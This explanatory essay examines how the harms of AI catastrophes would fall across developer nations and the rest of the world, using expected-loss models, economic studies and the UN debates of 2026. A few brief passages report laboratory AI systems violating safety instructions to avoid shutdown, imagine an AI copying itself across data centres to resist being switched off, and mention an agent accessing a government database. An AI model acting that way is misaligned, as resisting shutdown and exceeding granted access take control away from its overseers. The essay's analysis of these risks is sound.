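# AI catastrophes whose harms fall unequally across nations

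## Developer nations, catastrophic outcomes and external costs

Artificial intelligence (AI) that companies build in one country can harm people in every other country. The harm could range from a leaked database to human extinction. Most of the people at risk have no vote, court or regulator with power over those companies. A few governments do have that power, and how much risk they tolerate depends partly on how much of the harm would fall on their own citizens.

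### The developer nations

A developer nation is a country where companies or laboratories build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and whose government has authority over those builders. The two main developer nations at present are the United States and China. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, gives figures for their lead. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of chips that work together as one machine), China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13.

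These counts are rough because a list of known clusters omits secret ones, and a cluster may be in a different country from the firm that rents it. Still, the two countries have about nine-tenths of the total by both measures, and computing power is the input that the fewest other countries can afford.

Other countries control parts of the supply chain. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the finest chips, and TSMC in East Asia makes the chips themselves; each has 80 per cent or more of its market. That is leverage over supply, but it doesn't give a European or Asian government any say in how an American or Chinese company tests a finished model. The list of developer nations may also grow. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that India and some other countries of the global South could come to host the training of highly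 capable AI, and criticises researchers for treating such countries as marginal.

Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models in the UN panel's count, so companies initially make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. A company can harm people in its own country as well as abroad, but its government can regulate or tax it, and domestic victims can sue. Nobody has comparable authority over the developer nation itself, so the division between countries matters more here than the division between a company and the public around it.

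### Expected loss and externality

Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. If a hypothetical accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, 50,000 in the developer nation and 950,000 abroad, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths, 50 at home and 950 abroad. Suppose a safeguard costing $2 billion would remove the risk, and the government will pay $10 million for each expected death avoided. A planner who counts everyone would value the safeguard at $10 billion, five times its cost. But a government that counts only its own people would value it at $500 million and reject it.

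Economists call the 950 deaths an externality, which is a harm that falls on people who had no part in a decision and that the decision-maker does not have to bear. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes the river for the town downstream.

Leaving foreigners out does not always change the decision, though. If the safeguard cost $300 million, the same government would buy it for the sake of its own 50, and the other 950 would live without anyone having thought of them. So it matters how much of a loss falls abroad, and it matters separately whether the part that falls at home is big enough to move the government anyway. (A share of total harm and a comparison of risk per person can therefore point in different directions.)

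The selfish but competent government in the example is a baseline for how much protection from catastrophe the rest of the world would get without contributing anything. No real government matches it exactly. Some spend money on the safety of foreigners, and some neglect their own citizens.

Nobody knows the probabilities of the worst cases. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, said at the launch of its report that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the share of a disaster's expected deaths that would fall abroad does not depend on its probability. If 95 per cent of the deaths would occur abroad, so would 95 per cent of the expected deaths, whether the chance of the disaster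 is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Relative probabilities matter only when the expected deaths from different disasters are added together.

### Four classes of outcome

Abungu and colleagues use Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human wellbeing "on a global scale". This definition fits extinction better than it fits a disaster that wrecks only one region or the slow loss of a country's independence. Any account of how AI harms fall across nations should include the last two, so the four classes below are broader than that definition.

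Human extinction or worldwide loss of control over AI would be a shared outcome, because the loss per person would be about the same in developer nations such as the United States and China as elsewhere. For example, an AI system could learn to improve itself, copy itself into data centres on several continents and defeat every attempt to switch it off, until people no longer controlled their own future or were dead. This has not happened, but the UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reports that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) will obey their instructions.

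A regional catastrophe kills or ruins many people in some countries while others largely escape. For example, if terrorists used a model's help to make a new virus, countries without vaccine factories and well-equipped hospitals could lose millions of people, while countries that had them would suffer far less. The panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI, because it has less local resilience and less capacity to limit the damage. Under this definition, however, the developer nation might also be among the countries that suffer.

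Another kind of harm is misuse or accident abroad, where a system from the developer nation goes wrong, or a criminal misuses it, in another country. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts that Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an agent built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. This was not a catastrophe, but a grave case would have the same form, such as patients dying when foreign software fails in a hospital network or a power grid. These cases differ from regional catastrophes in scale, and a bad enough case of misuse would become one.

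In the last class of catastrophe, the AI works as intended. An aligned AI reliably does what those who control it intend, whoever they are, and their intentions may be bad for everyone else. Picture a small country whose banks, ministries and clinics all run on AI from one developer nation. That nation asks for mining rights and a vote at the UN, and makes it known that it could cut off the service. If the small country cannot refuse, now or later, it lives in subordination. The UN panel addresses a milder version of this problem when it writes that wider global access to computing power, among other measures, would make lagging countries less dependent and so weaken the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". According to the Arabic daily Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further before the UN Security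 Council. He said that the two main ways AI could go badly were loss of control and a concentration of power that would let one person, company or state use the strongest models to impose its view of the world on others.

Subordination differs from the other classes because the developer nation may well gain from it. A developer nation gains nothing from a foreign epidemic, but it could benefit from a foreign government that cannot refuse its demands. If so, a developer nation that considers only its own interests will count the outcome as a benefit as well as ignore the cost to others.

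Most surveys of AI risk sort dangers by their cause. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets. This suits engineers and regulators, because different causes need different safeguards, but it does not show who is harmed. A malfunction can kill everyone or cut the power in one foreign city, and malicious use can harm the country that built the model or one that has never had a data centre.

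A single figure for "AI risk" hides which countries would bear the harm. Two imaginary technologies could each have an expected loss of a million deaths, one entirely from a 1-in-8,000 chance of human extinction and the other from regional disasters that never reach the United States. Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, so a selfish American government would count some 40,000 expected deaths from the extinction risk and none from the regional disasters. It would therefore have a stronger motive to prevent the extinction risk, even though the total expected loss is the same.

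The remedy also depends on whether the developer nation shares the loss. If it does, good evidence may be enough, because a government that understands the danger has its own reasons to guard against it. Evidence alone changes little when the loss is external, because a selfish government can accept it and still do nothing. Other countries then need something to bargain with, such as a treaty, a claim for damages or control of a supply that the developer nation wants.

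Governments do seem to agree more readily on losses they share. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, found the major powers converging on four worries: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that operators cannot control. Its case for cooperation depends on these outcomes being catastrophic for all the powers at once. That is plausible for an uncontrollable system, but less obvious for a cyberattack on a third country's power grid or propaganda aimed at another country's voters. The four worries also do not include subordination.

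### The UN debates of September 2026

Governments discussed who bears the risks of AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level meetings in New York. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, compared with 5 statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, presided. In his closing remarks, he said many delegations had framed AI as a matter of who designs it and who benefits, then added, "Who bears the risks, and who is accountable when harm occurs". *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes both him and Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive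 standards they had little part in shaping.

She had some grounds for her complaint about standards. The UN panel cites a finding by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. But Wagner was talking at least as much about money as about catastrophe, and warned against repeating the "economic imbalances of previous decades". The speeches are good evidence that governments outside the developer nations worry about which countries AI will harm, but they don't show how much of that harm would be catastrophic.

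In his last speech to the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres told the countries leading AI development that they "must share information on emerging safety risks", cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards (Cyprus Mail, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). He also presented AI and climate change as parts of the same story about who has power and who is denied it. The comparison fits in particular because much of the damage from climate change also falls on people who had little to do with causing it.

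US President Donald Trump denied that the danger was serious. According to The Straits Times, he likened people who warn that "AI is going to kill us all" to those who had made failed predictions about global warming. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI but would watch the technology closely. His argument was about extinction. Even if he is right, a regional epidemic, a failure in a foreign hospital and a government that cannot refuse a demand would all remain possible, since none requires AI to kill everyone.

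On 23 September, the Security Council held its first session devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, told it that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

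Meanwhile, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had announced a proposal for the two developer nations to notify each other of AI incidents with implications for national security. Cyprus Mail also describes the mechanism, which Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were to consider at their summit that week. Each country would gain from early warning of an accident in the other. Under the mechanism as described, Congo and Bangladesh would hear of an incident only if Washington or Beijing chose to tell them.

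Rahman asked who bears the risks. A narrower question is which classes of loss a developer nation would already take into account if it cared only about its own people. We need that answer to know whether the countries that bear the risks can rely on the self-interest of the countries that create them.

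## Two ways to measure how much risk falls abroad

Two measures help show when other countries can rely on a developer nation's self-interest. The headcount share is the fraction of total expected harm that falls on people outside the developer nation. Excess foreign risk is the expected loss per person abroad minus the expected loss per person at home. If American AI caused human extinction, the headcount share would be about 96 per cent and the excess foreign risk would be zero. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that the risk is almost wholly external, or the second to argue that none of it is. Which measure matters depends on the decision the government has to make.

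### The formulas

For each possible outcome, let p be its probability, h the average loss per person at home and f the average loss per person abroad. Death counts as 1. An outcome that kills one foreigner in a hundred therefore has f = 0.01, and a loss that people consider a tenth as bad as death counts as 0.1 for each person who suffers it. Let H be the number of people at home and F the number abroad. With Σ meaning the sum over all outcomes:

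headcount share = Σ p f F ÷ Σ p (h H + f F)

excess foreign risk = Σ p (f − h)

The excess is easier to interpret when divided by the expected loss per person abroad, giving Σ p (f − h) ÷ Σ p f. A fraction of 0 means that a foreigner runs the same risk as someone in the developer nation. A fraction of 1 means that people in the developer nation run no risk, and the fraction goes above 1 if they gain from what harms foreigners.

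The table applies both measures to the United States, which has 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. The accident is the hypothetical one from the previous section, which kills 50,000 people at home and 950,000 abroad. The epidemic is also hypothetical.

| Outcome | Loss per American | Loss per foreigner | Headcount share | Excess as a fraction of foreign loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 1 | 96% | 0% |
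| Accident that kills a million people | 0.00015 | 0.00012 | 95% | −22% |
| Epidemic that kills 1 American in 1,000 and 1 foreigner in 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 99.6% | 90% |

An American is slightly more likely than a foreigner to die in the accident, even though foreigners make up 95 per cent of the dead, because they are 96 per cent of humanity. The epidemic is ten times as deadly abroad, yet its headcount share is less than four points higher than that of extinction. Because Americans are so few, nearly any disaster that spreads around the world has a headcount share above 90 per cent. For China, which has about 1.4 billion people, the headcount share of extinction is lower, at 83 per cent, though a Chinese person would be no worse off than an American.

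When we add up expected losses across outcomes, the outcome with the largest expected loss dominates the total. Suppose extinction has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the epidemic a chance of 1 in 100. Each foreigner's expected loss is then 0.0011, of which 0.001 comes from extinction. The excess is only 8 per cent of that expected loss, even though the epidemic is ten times as likely as extinction.

Both measures treat everyone outside the developer nation as one group, so they can hide losses concentrated in a single country. If a disaster killed 25 million people in one foreign country and about 1.1 million Americans, the average loss would be the same at home and abroad, and the excess would be zero.

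### The decision to build

Suppose one government, with no rival to worry about, decides whether to build an AI that would benefit everyone in the world by the same amount. A selfish government compares the benefit per person with Σ p h, the expected loss per person at home. A global planner, who counts harms and benefits to all people, compares it with the average loss across the whole world. With a little algebra, that average is:

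Σ p h + F ÷ (H + F) × Σ p (f − h)

So the planner's figure differs from the selfish government's only by the excess foreign risk multiplied by the fraction of humanity that lives abroad. If the excess is zero, the two reach the same answer even though 96 per cent of the people who might die are foreigners, because foreigners are also 96 per cent of those who might benefit.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the sake of growth. He values survival using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people or governments will pay to cut small risks of death, expressed per death avoided. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total to avoid one expected death. American agencies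 use a VSL of about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years of life, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times the $40,000 Jones uses for annual consumption per person.

In his simplest model, each extra year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and brings a fixed chance of killing everyone. If that chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss is worth 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so the AI is worth running. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected loss is worth 12 per cent, and the right choice is to stop at once. The number of people multiplies both the gain and the loss, so the answer is the same for 340 million Americans as for 8.2 billion people who resemble them.

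How long Jones's planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists represent with a parameter γ. With γ = 1 and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, multiplies consumption by 55 and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

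A second model calculates the highest acceptable level of a single risk that society takes or refuses once. For an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, the cutoff is about 35 per cent if γ is just above 1, 4.9 per cent if γ is 2 and 1.9 per cent if γ is 3. Even infinite consumption raises the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent, because people who already live well gain little from more goods. Longer life raises them much more. If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoffs with 10 per cent growth are 29 per cent for γ = 2 and 26.5 per cent for γ = 3. A selfish but competent government might therefore take a very large risk with its own people's lives and everyone else's. That decision would be alarming, but a planner with the same values would also make it.

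All this assumes that people abroad benefit as much as people at home, and they may not. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year in the developer nation and 5 per cent elsewhere, and everyone values a year of life at six years' consumption. People at home should then accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7 per cent, but people abroad should accept only up to 0.8 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, the developer nation would build an AI that foreigners would be right to refuse. Excess foreign risk measures only losses, so it is zero here and does not reveal this conflict.

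Differences in income have the opposite effect. Jones points out that people in the poorest countries would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption means more to them. With γ = 2 in his simple model, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at two and a half years' consumption, compared with six for the average American. For the same 10 per cent growth, that person should accept an annual risk of up to 4 per cent. A rich developer nation could then be more cautious than many foreigners would want, provided the growth reached them.

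### The decision to spend on prevention

A nation that funds prevention bears the whole cost, but everyone shares the benefit. If American-funded researchers find a way to keep advanced AI under control, a Bangladeshi becomes as safe from extinction as a Californian. Economists call such a benefit a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the idea helps with advanced AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

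A programme that cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, 340,000 Americans and nearly 7.9 million people elsewhere. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the American lives are worth $3.4 trillion, about 12 per cent of a year's American GDP. A planner who used the same value for everyone would value the programme at $82 trillion. If it cost $5 trillion, an American government that counted only American lives would turn it down, although it would be worth 16 times its price to the world as a whole.

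The headcount share matters when a government decides how much to spend on safety. The American government counts the roughly 4 per cent of the benefit that goes to Americans and leaves out the 96 per cent that goes to foreigners, even though everyone faces the same risk. A government can therefore spend far too little on making a dangerous machine safe even if it is right about whether to build it.

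The $82 trillion figure is somewhat unrealistic, though. It is around 70 per cent of the world's annual income, and most of the people whose lives it values at $10 million could never pay that much for their own safety. VSLs are lower in poorer countries. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones's later work on AI risk, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) notes that European GDP per person and European VSL estimates are both about half the American figures.

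If VSL rose in step with income everywhere, each country's share of the benefit would equal its share of world income. The United States has about a quarter of world income at market exchange rates. The same programme would then be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans and between $13 trillion and $14 trillion to everyone together, so the planner would value it at four times the American figure instead of 24 times. (The American share is nearer 15 per cent if we adjust incomes for local prices, which makes the ratio about seven.)

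Which version is better depends on what we want to know. With VSL scaled to income, an average foreign life counts for about $1.3 million, an eighth of an American one, and a planner who cares equally about everyone has no reason to accept that. But the scaled version is a better guide to what other countries might contribute if each paid for the safety of its own people. On that basis, a treaty that shared the cost could raise about four times as much as the United States would spend alone, rather than 24 times as much.

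### How much a selfish government should spend

Neglecting foreigners would do less damage if the risk to Americans' own lives were enough to justify generous spending on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, argues that it is. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is 10 or 20 years away, that could justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income every year, less an allowance for the chance that the spending may not work.

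Jones's model makes that allowance explicit. In the baseline, extinction has a 1 per cent chance over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even if people are assumed to care only about themselves, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Across these runs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs and zero in 33 per cent, typically because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it.

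These results depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured, especially how much safety a dollar buys. But smaller budgets can be justified with much weaker assumptions. In lecture slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP. At a VSL of $10 million, the American lives saved would be enough to justify that sum if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000. For a planner who uses the same VSL worldwide, the cut need only be 1 in 820,000. A selfish government would therefore still buy the most effective safeguards, but it would wrongly reject those that cost $100 billion and cut the chance of extinction by an amount between those two figures.

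Chevalier first objects that Jones does not say who would spend the money. His formula for the risk includes the number of people who each contribute, which he sets to 1, so the people who pay are the same as the people who benefit. She suggests reading the model as if every national government paid in proportion to its GDP, which would require remarkable cooperation.

If the United States paid alone, its best budget would depend on whose GDP is meant by "a full year's GDP" in the baseline. It could be American GDP, since Jones takes his figures for income and the value of life from the United States. The best budget would then still be 15.8 per cent of GDP, and the rest of the world would get its safety free. But if removing half of the avoidable risk takes a year of the whole world's GDP, a country with a quarter of world income buys only a quarter as much safety with each percentage point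 of GDP it spends. Under Jones's formula, the best American budget then falls to about 1.5 per cent, and the best budget for a country with less than about 24 per cent of world income is zero. Jones therefore makes a strong case that humanity should spend heavily, but a much weaker case that any one nation would find it worthwhile to do so alone.

### What the United States has paid to stop asteroids

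Chevalier also doubts that governments value protection from extinction the way they value road safety. When people stayed at home during the pandemic, they protected themselves most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country cannot keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. She therefore compares AI in this respect to asteroids, which Jones mentions briefly. A large asteroid could destroy civilisation, and people may not know where a smaller one will land until very late.

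In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier uses the cost of this work to infer how much the United States was paying per American life. Each year, the chance of a collision that could end civilisation is about 1 in 700,000. The chance of one that could destroy a city is about 1 in 20,000, but the United States covers only 2 per cent of the Earth's surface. The combined risk that an asteroid destroys the country or a substantial part of it is therefore about 2.4 in a million a year. She guesses that NASA's programme has halved this risk. Over ten years, that would reduce it by 12 in a million and avoid about 4,000 expected American deaths, for a cost she generously puts at $3 billion. This implies that the United States paid around $0.75 million per American life, compared with the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones for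 the value of life after a ten-year wait.

The calculation is rough, as she says. The true figure is higher if the mission went better than its planners expected, or if each further dollar buys less safety than the last. On the other hand, she counts only ten years of a reduction she takes to be permanent. Only large errors would close a tenfold gap.

The United States seems to have spent a tenth of what its own citizens' lives would justify. Neglect of foreigners cannot explain that gap, because the calculation leaves them out. If we include the rest of the world and count only the collisions that could end civilisation, the cost falls to roughly $50,000 per life. So the American government undervalued the domestic benefit and also ignored a foreign benefit many times larger.

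In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, so public indifference is not the obvious reason. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge and so be unable to tell whether the government is doing enough. Judging the probability is harder for AI than for asteroids, which astronomers can at least count.

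Other governments have behaved much as the public-good argument predicts. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, in line with its lower VSL, and Chevalier finds no meaningful spending anywhere else. She expects a stronger temptation to free-ride (enjoy a benefit while others pay for it) with AI, because holding back the technology also means giving up income.

### Foreigners or future people

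A selfish government ignores people who are not yet born and people who live in other countries. Both omissions reduce what it will spend on preventing extinction, and there is some disagreement about which does more harm.

The researcher Carl Shulman raised the problem of risk to foreigners in an online debate about Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which a single decision-maker balances consumption against safety for the whole world. Shulman objected that assuming a single decision-maker removes nearly all of the problem. By the same logic, the world would have no nuclear weapons, since humanity as a whole gains nothing from pointing them at itself. In reality, the decisions are made by governments that each represent a small part of humanity, and by politicians who worry about the next election. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a separate discussion of the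 same model, found Shulman's criticisms persuasive.

Another participant agreed that governments care too little about foreigners but thought their neglect of the future mattered more. This person guessed that the United States would pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce the risk if it cared equally about everyone alive, and many orders of magnitude more if it cared as much about its own distant future as about the present. Shulman replied that the danger to people now alive is enough to justify plenty of spending on safety. He added that concern for the distant future can make governments more reckless, because it also raises the value of winning control of that future. For example, some scientists argued for a preventive war while the United States was the only nuclear power, partly because they feared long-run totalitarianism.

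The guess of ten times is reasonable because it falls between the ratios of four and 24 above. The figure of many orders of magnitude may also be right about how much the future is worth, but spending would rise far less. When Jones adds concern for one future generation the size of today's population, with lives twice as valuable, the best budget rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. The baseline budget already removes two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove, so further spending can't reduce the risk much more.

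Shulman makes the stronger case about what governments should do first. A government can justify a large safety budget without an unusual concern for the distant future, and an agreement to share the costs among people now alive would achieve much of what such a concern would. The asteroid figures suggest that governments often fail to look after even the living people they represent, a cause that neither of them put first.

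### The social cost of carbon

American regulators have argued for years about whether to count harm to foreigners, in connection with climate change. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. When an agency proposes a rule that cuts emissions, it can multiply the tonnes avoided by this figure and compare the result with the cost. The estimate can include damage everywhere or only damage within the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives the main official figures:

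| Estimate | Damage counted | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency group, 2010 | Worldwide | 50 | 2.5% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2019 | United States | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% |
| Interagency group, 2021 | Worldwide | 89 | 2.5% |
| EPA, 2023 | Worldwide | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% |

The worldwide figures are for emissions in 2030, and the table mixes dollars from different years. Counting damage abroad explains only part of the difference between $8 and $380, because the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future damage, also changed. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $138 today at a rate of 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and just over $1 at 7 per cent. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the EPA's middle estimate from 2023, at a rate of 2 per cent, as $230 a tonne for emissions in 2030.

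Still, the choice can decide whether a rule stays in place. A rule that costs $60 for each tonne it avoids appears worth the cost if avoiding a tonne is valued at $89 or $230, but not if it is valued at $8. The Congressional Research Service reports that the low estimates contributed to the repeal or revision of several rules during Trump's first term.

Besides appealing to altruism, supporters of the worldwide figure argue that climate damage abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries may cut their own emissions if the United States counts the harm it does to them. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate, and they think federal analysis should be concerned with Americans. In 2003, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to focus on domestic effects in regulatory analysis, but its 2023 revision of that guidance recommended worldwide estimates for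 greenhouse gases. The Institute for Policy Integrity notes that a federal court rejected the first Trump administration's approach of leaving out all climate impacts beyond American borders.

The second Trump administration has returned to the domestic approach and gone further. In the May 2025 White House memorandum *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) tells agencies to consider only the domestic effects of greenhouse gases unless the law requires more. Even when a court ruling obliges an agency to quantify emissions, Clark says it should not put a dollar value on the damage, because the uncertainties are "too great". Jones's estimates for AI would also fail that standard, since the chance of extinction is far more uncertain than the effects of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

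In 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It concluded that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to set vehicle emission standards to address global climate change, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains. One of its arguments, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, was that "air pollution" in the Act means only pollution with local or regional effects. On that reading, the Act does not cover any of the harm from greenhouse gases, even the harm to Americans, because the harm spreads worldwide.

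A domestic-only rule would have a similar effect on AI safety. Imagine a safety standard that costs American companies $1 trillion and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage point. A regulator who counted only American lives, at $10 million each, would put the benefit at $340 billion and reject the standard. Counting foreign lives too would raise the benefit to about $1.4 trillion if the value of a life were scaled to income, or $8.2 trillion if every life were valued at $10 million, and the standard would pass either way.

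## Extinction and worldwide loss of control

The argument that a developer nation fully shares the loss from human extinction has three premises:

- Everyone dies, so no country escapes.
- Each death is an equal loss, so the average loss per person is the same at home and abroad.
- The government treats the deaths of its own people as a loss when it decides what to build.

If all three are true, excess foreign risk is zero. If everyone also benefits equally, a selfish government and a global planner make the same choice about what to build.

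The argument also covers some outcomes in which people survive. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals that nobody intended, might take power from every government and leave the population alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this permanent disempowerment if humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to recover it. People could still live comfortably. Disempowerment differs from extinction, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* remains alive, and from irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. Everyone would lose control under disempowerment, so the United States and China would be as powerless as Bangladesh.

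### Who might survive

Extinction means that everyone dies, but a disaster can be terrible without causing it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. For example, an AI that brought down every bank and power grid would not by itself kill the people of a remote farming village. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why efforts to stop the disaster, survive it and recover from it would all fail.

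Survivors would probably not be spread evenly. If an uncontrolled AI wrecked the systems that supply food, power and medicine, a rich developer nation with grain stores and a working army might lose half its people, while countries that import their food and medicine might lose nine-tenths of theirs. The excess would then be 0.4, or 44 per cent of the loss per person abroad. The developer nation could instead lose more than other countries, because it may depend on AI more than anyone else and much of the fighting over the data centres would take place on its territory. If it lost nine-tenths of its people and other countries lost half, the excess would be minus 80 per cent.

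Nobody knows which pattern is more likely, but neither changes the total much unless these disasters often leave survivors. If nine out of ten killed everyone and the tenth followed the pattern that favours the developer nation, the excess would be only 4 per cent of the expected loss abroad.

Disempowerment could be uneven in other ways. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people might gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back, even without a disaster. Countries that adopt AI fastest would presumably reach that point first, and developer nations are likely to be among them. They would also have more to lose, since an American government that gave up control would lose its power over world affairs as well as its power at home, whereas a small country has little power abroad to lose. Excess foreign risk could therefore be negative. On the other hand, a misaligned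 AI might keep some of the preferences its makers gave it, and those might favour the makers' compatriots. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to treat equal loss as certain when people survive.

### Differences in age, health and income

A healthy child would lose more years of life to extinction than a dying man would, so a country's average loss depends on its people's age and health. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates the world average at 40 remaining years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of 73. People in poor countries tend to be younger than those in rich ones but live shorter lives, so the two differences partly cancel out.

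People also differ in what they could gain. Bostrom considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that could reverse ageing and hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching the AI kills everyone immediately. Compared with never launching it, an immediate launch raises life expectancy if

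(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 per cent. The size of the hoped-for gain produces this startling figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 per cent. The table applies the same rule to two other cases.

| Who decides | Years left without the AI | Average years left if the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, ageing reversed | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
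| Average person, 20 extra years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Old leader, 20 extra years | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| Average foreigner, 1-in-10 chance of 20 extra years | 40 | 42 | 5% |

A government can also launch the AI later, after more safety research. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. About 170,000 people die every day, so with each year of delay, more people alive today die before they can benefit. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system.

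He concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied. If a planner also gives extra weight to the worst off (prioritarianism), the best launch date for the world is earlier still. Jones makes a similar point about poorer people and growth, and both points hold only if the benefits reach the poor.

In the last row of the table, foreigners have a 1-in-10 chance of receiving the treatment and should refuse any launch with a risk above 5 per cent. People in the developer nation who were sure of receiving it would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. Everyone would lose the same 40 years if the launch failed, yet at a risk of 20 per cent the developer nation would go ahead and foreigners would have good reason to object.

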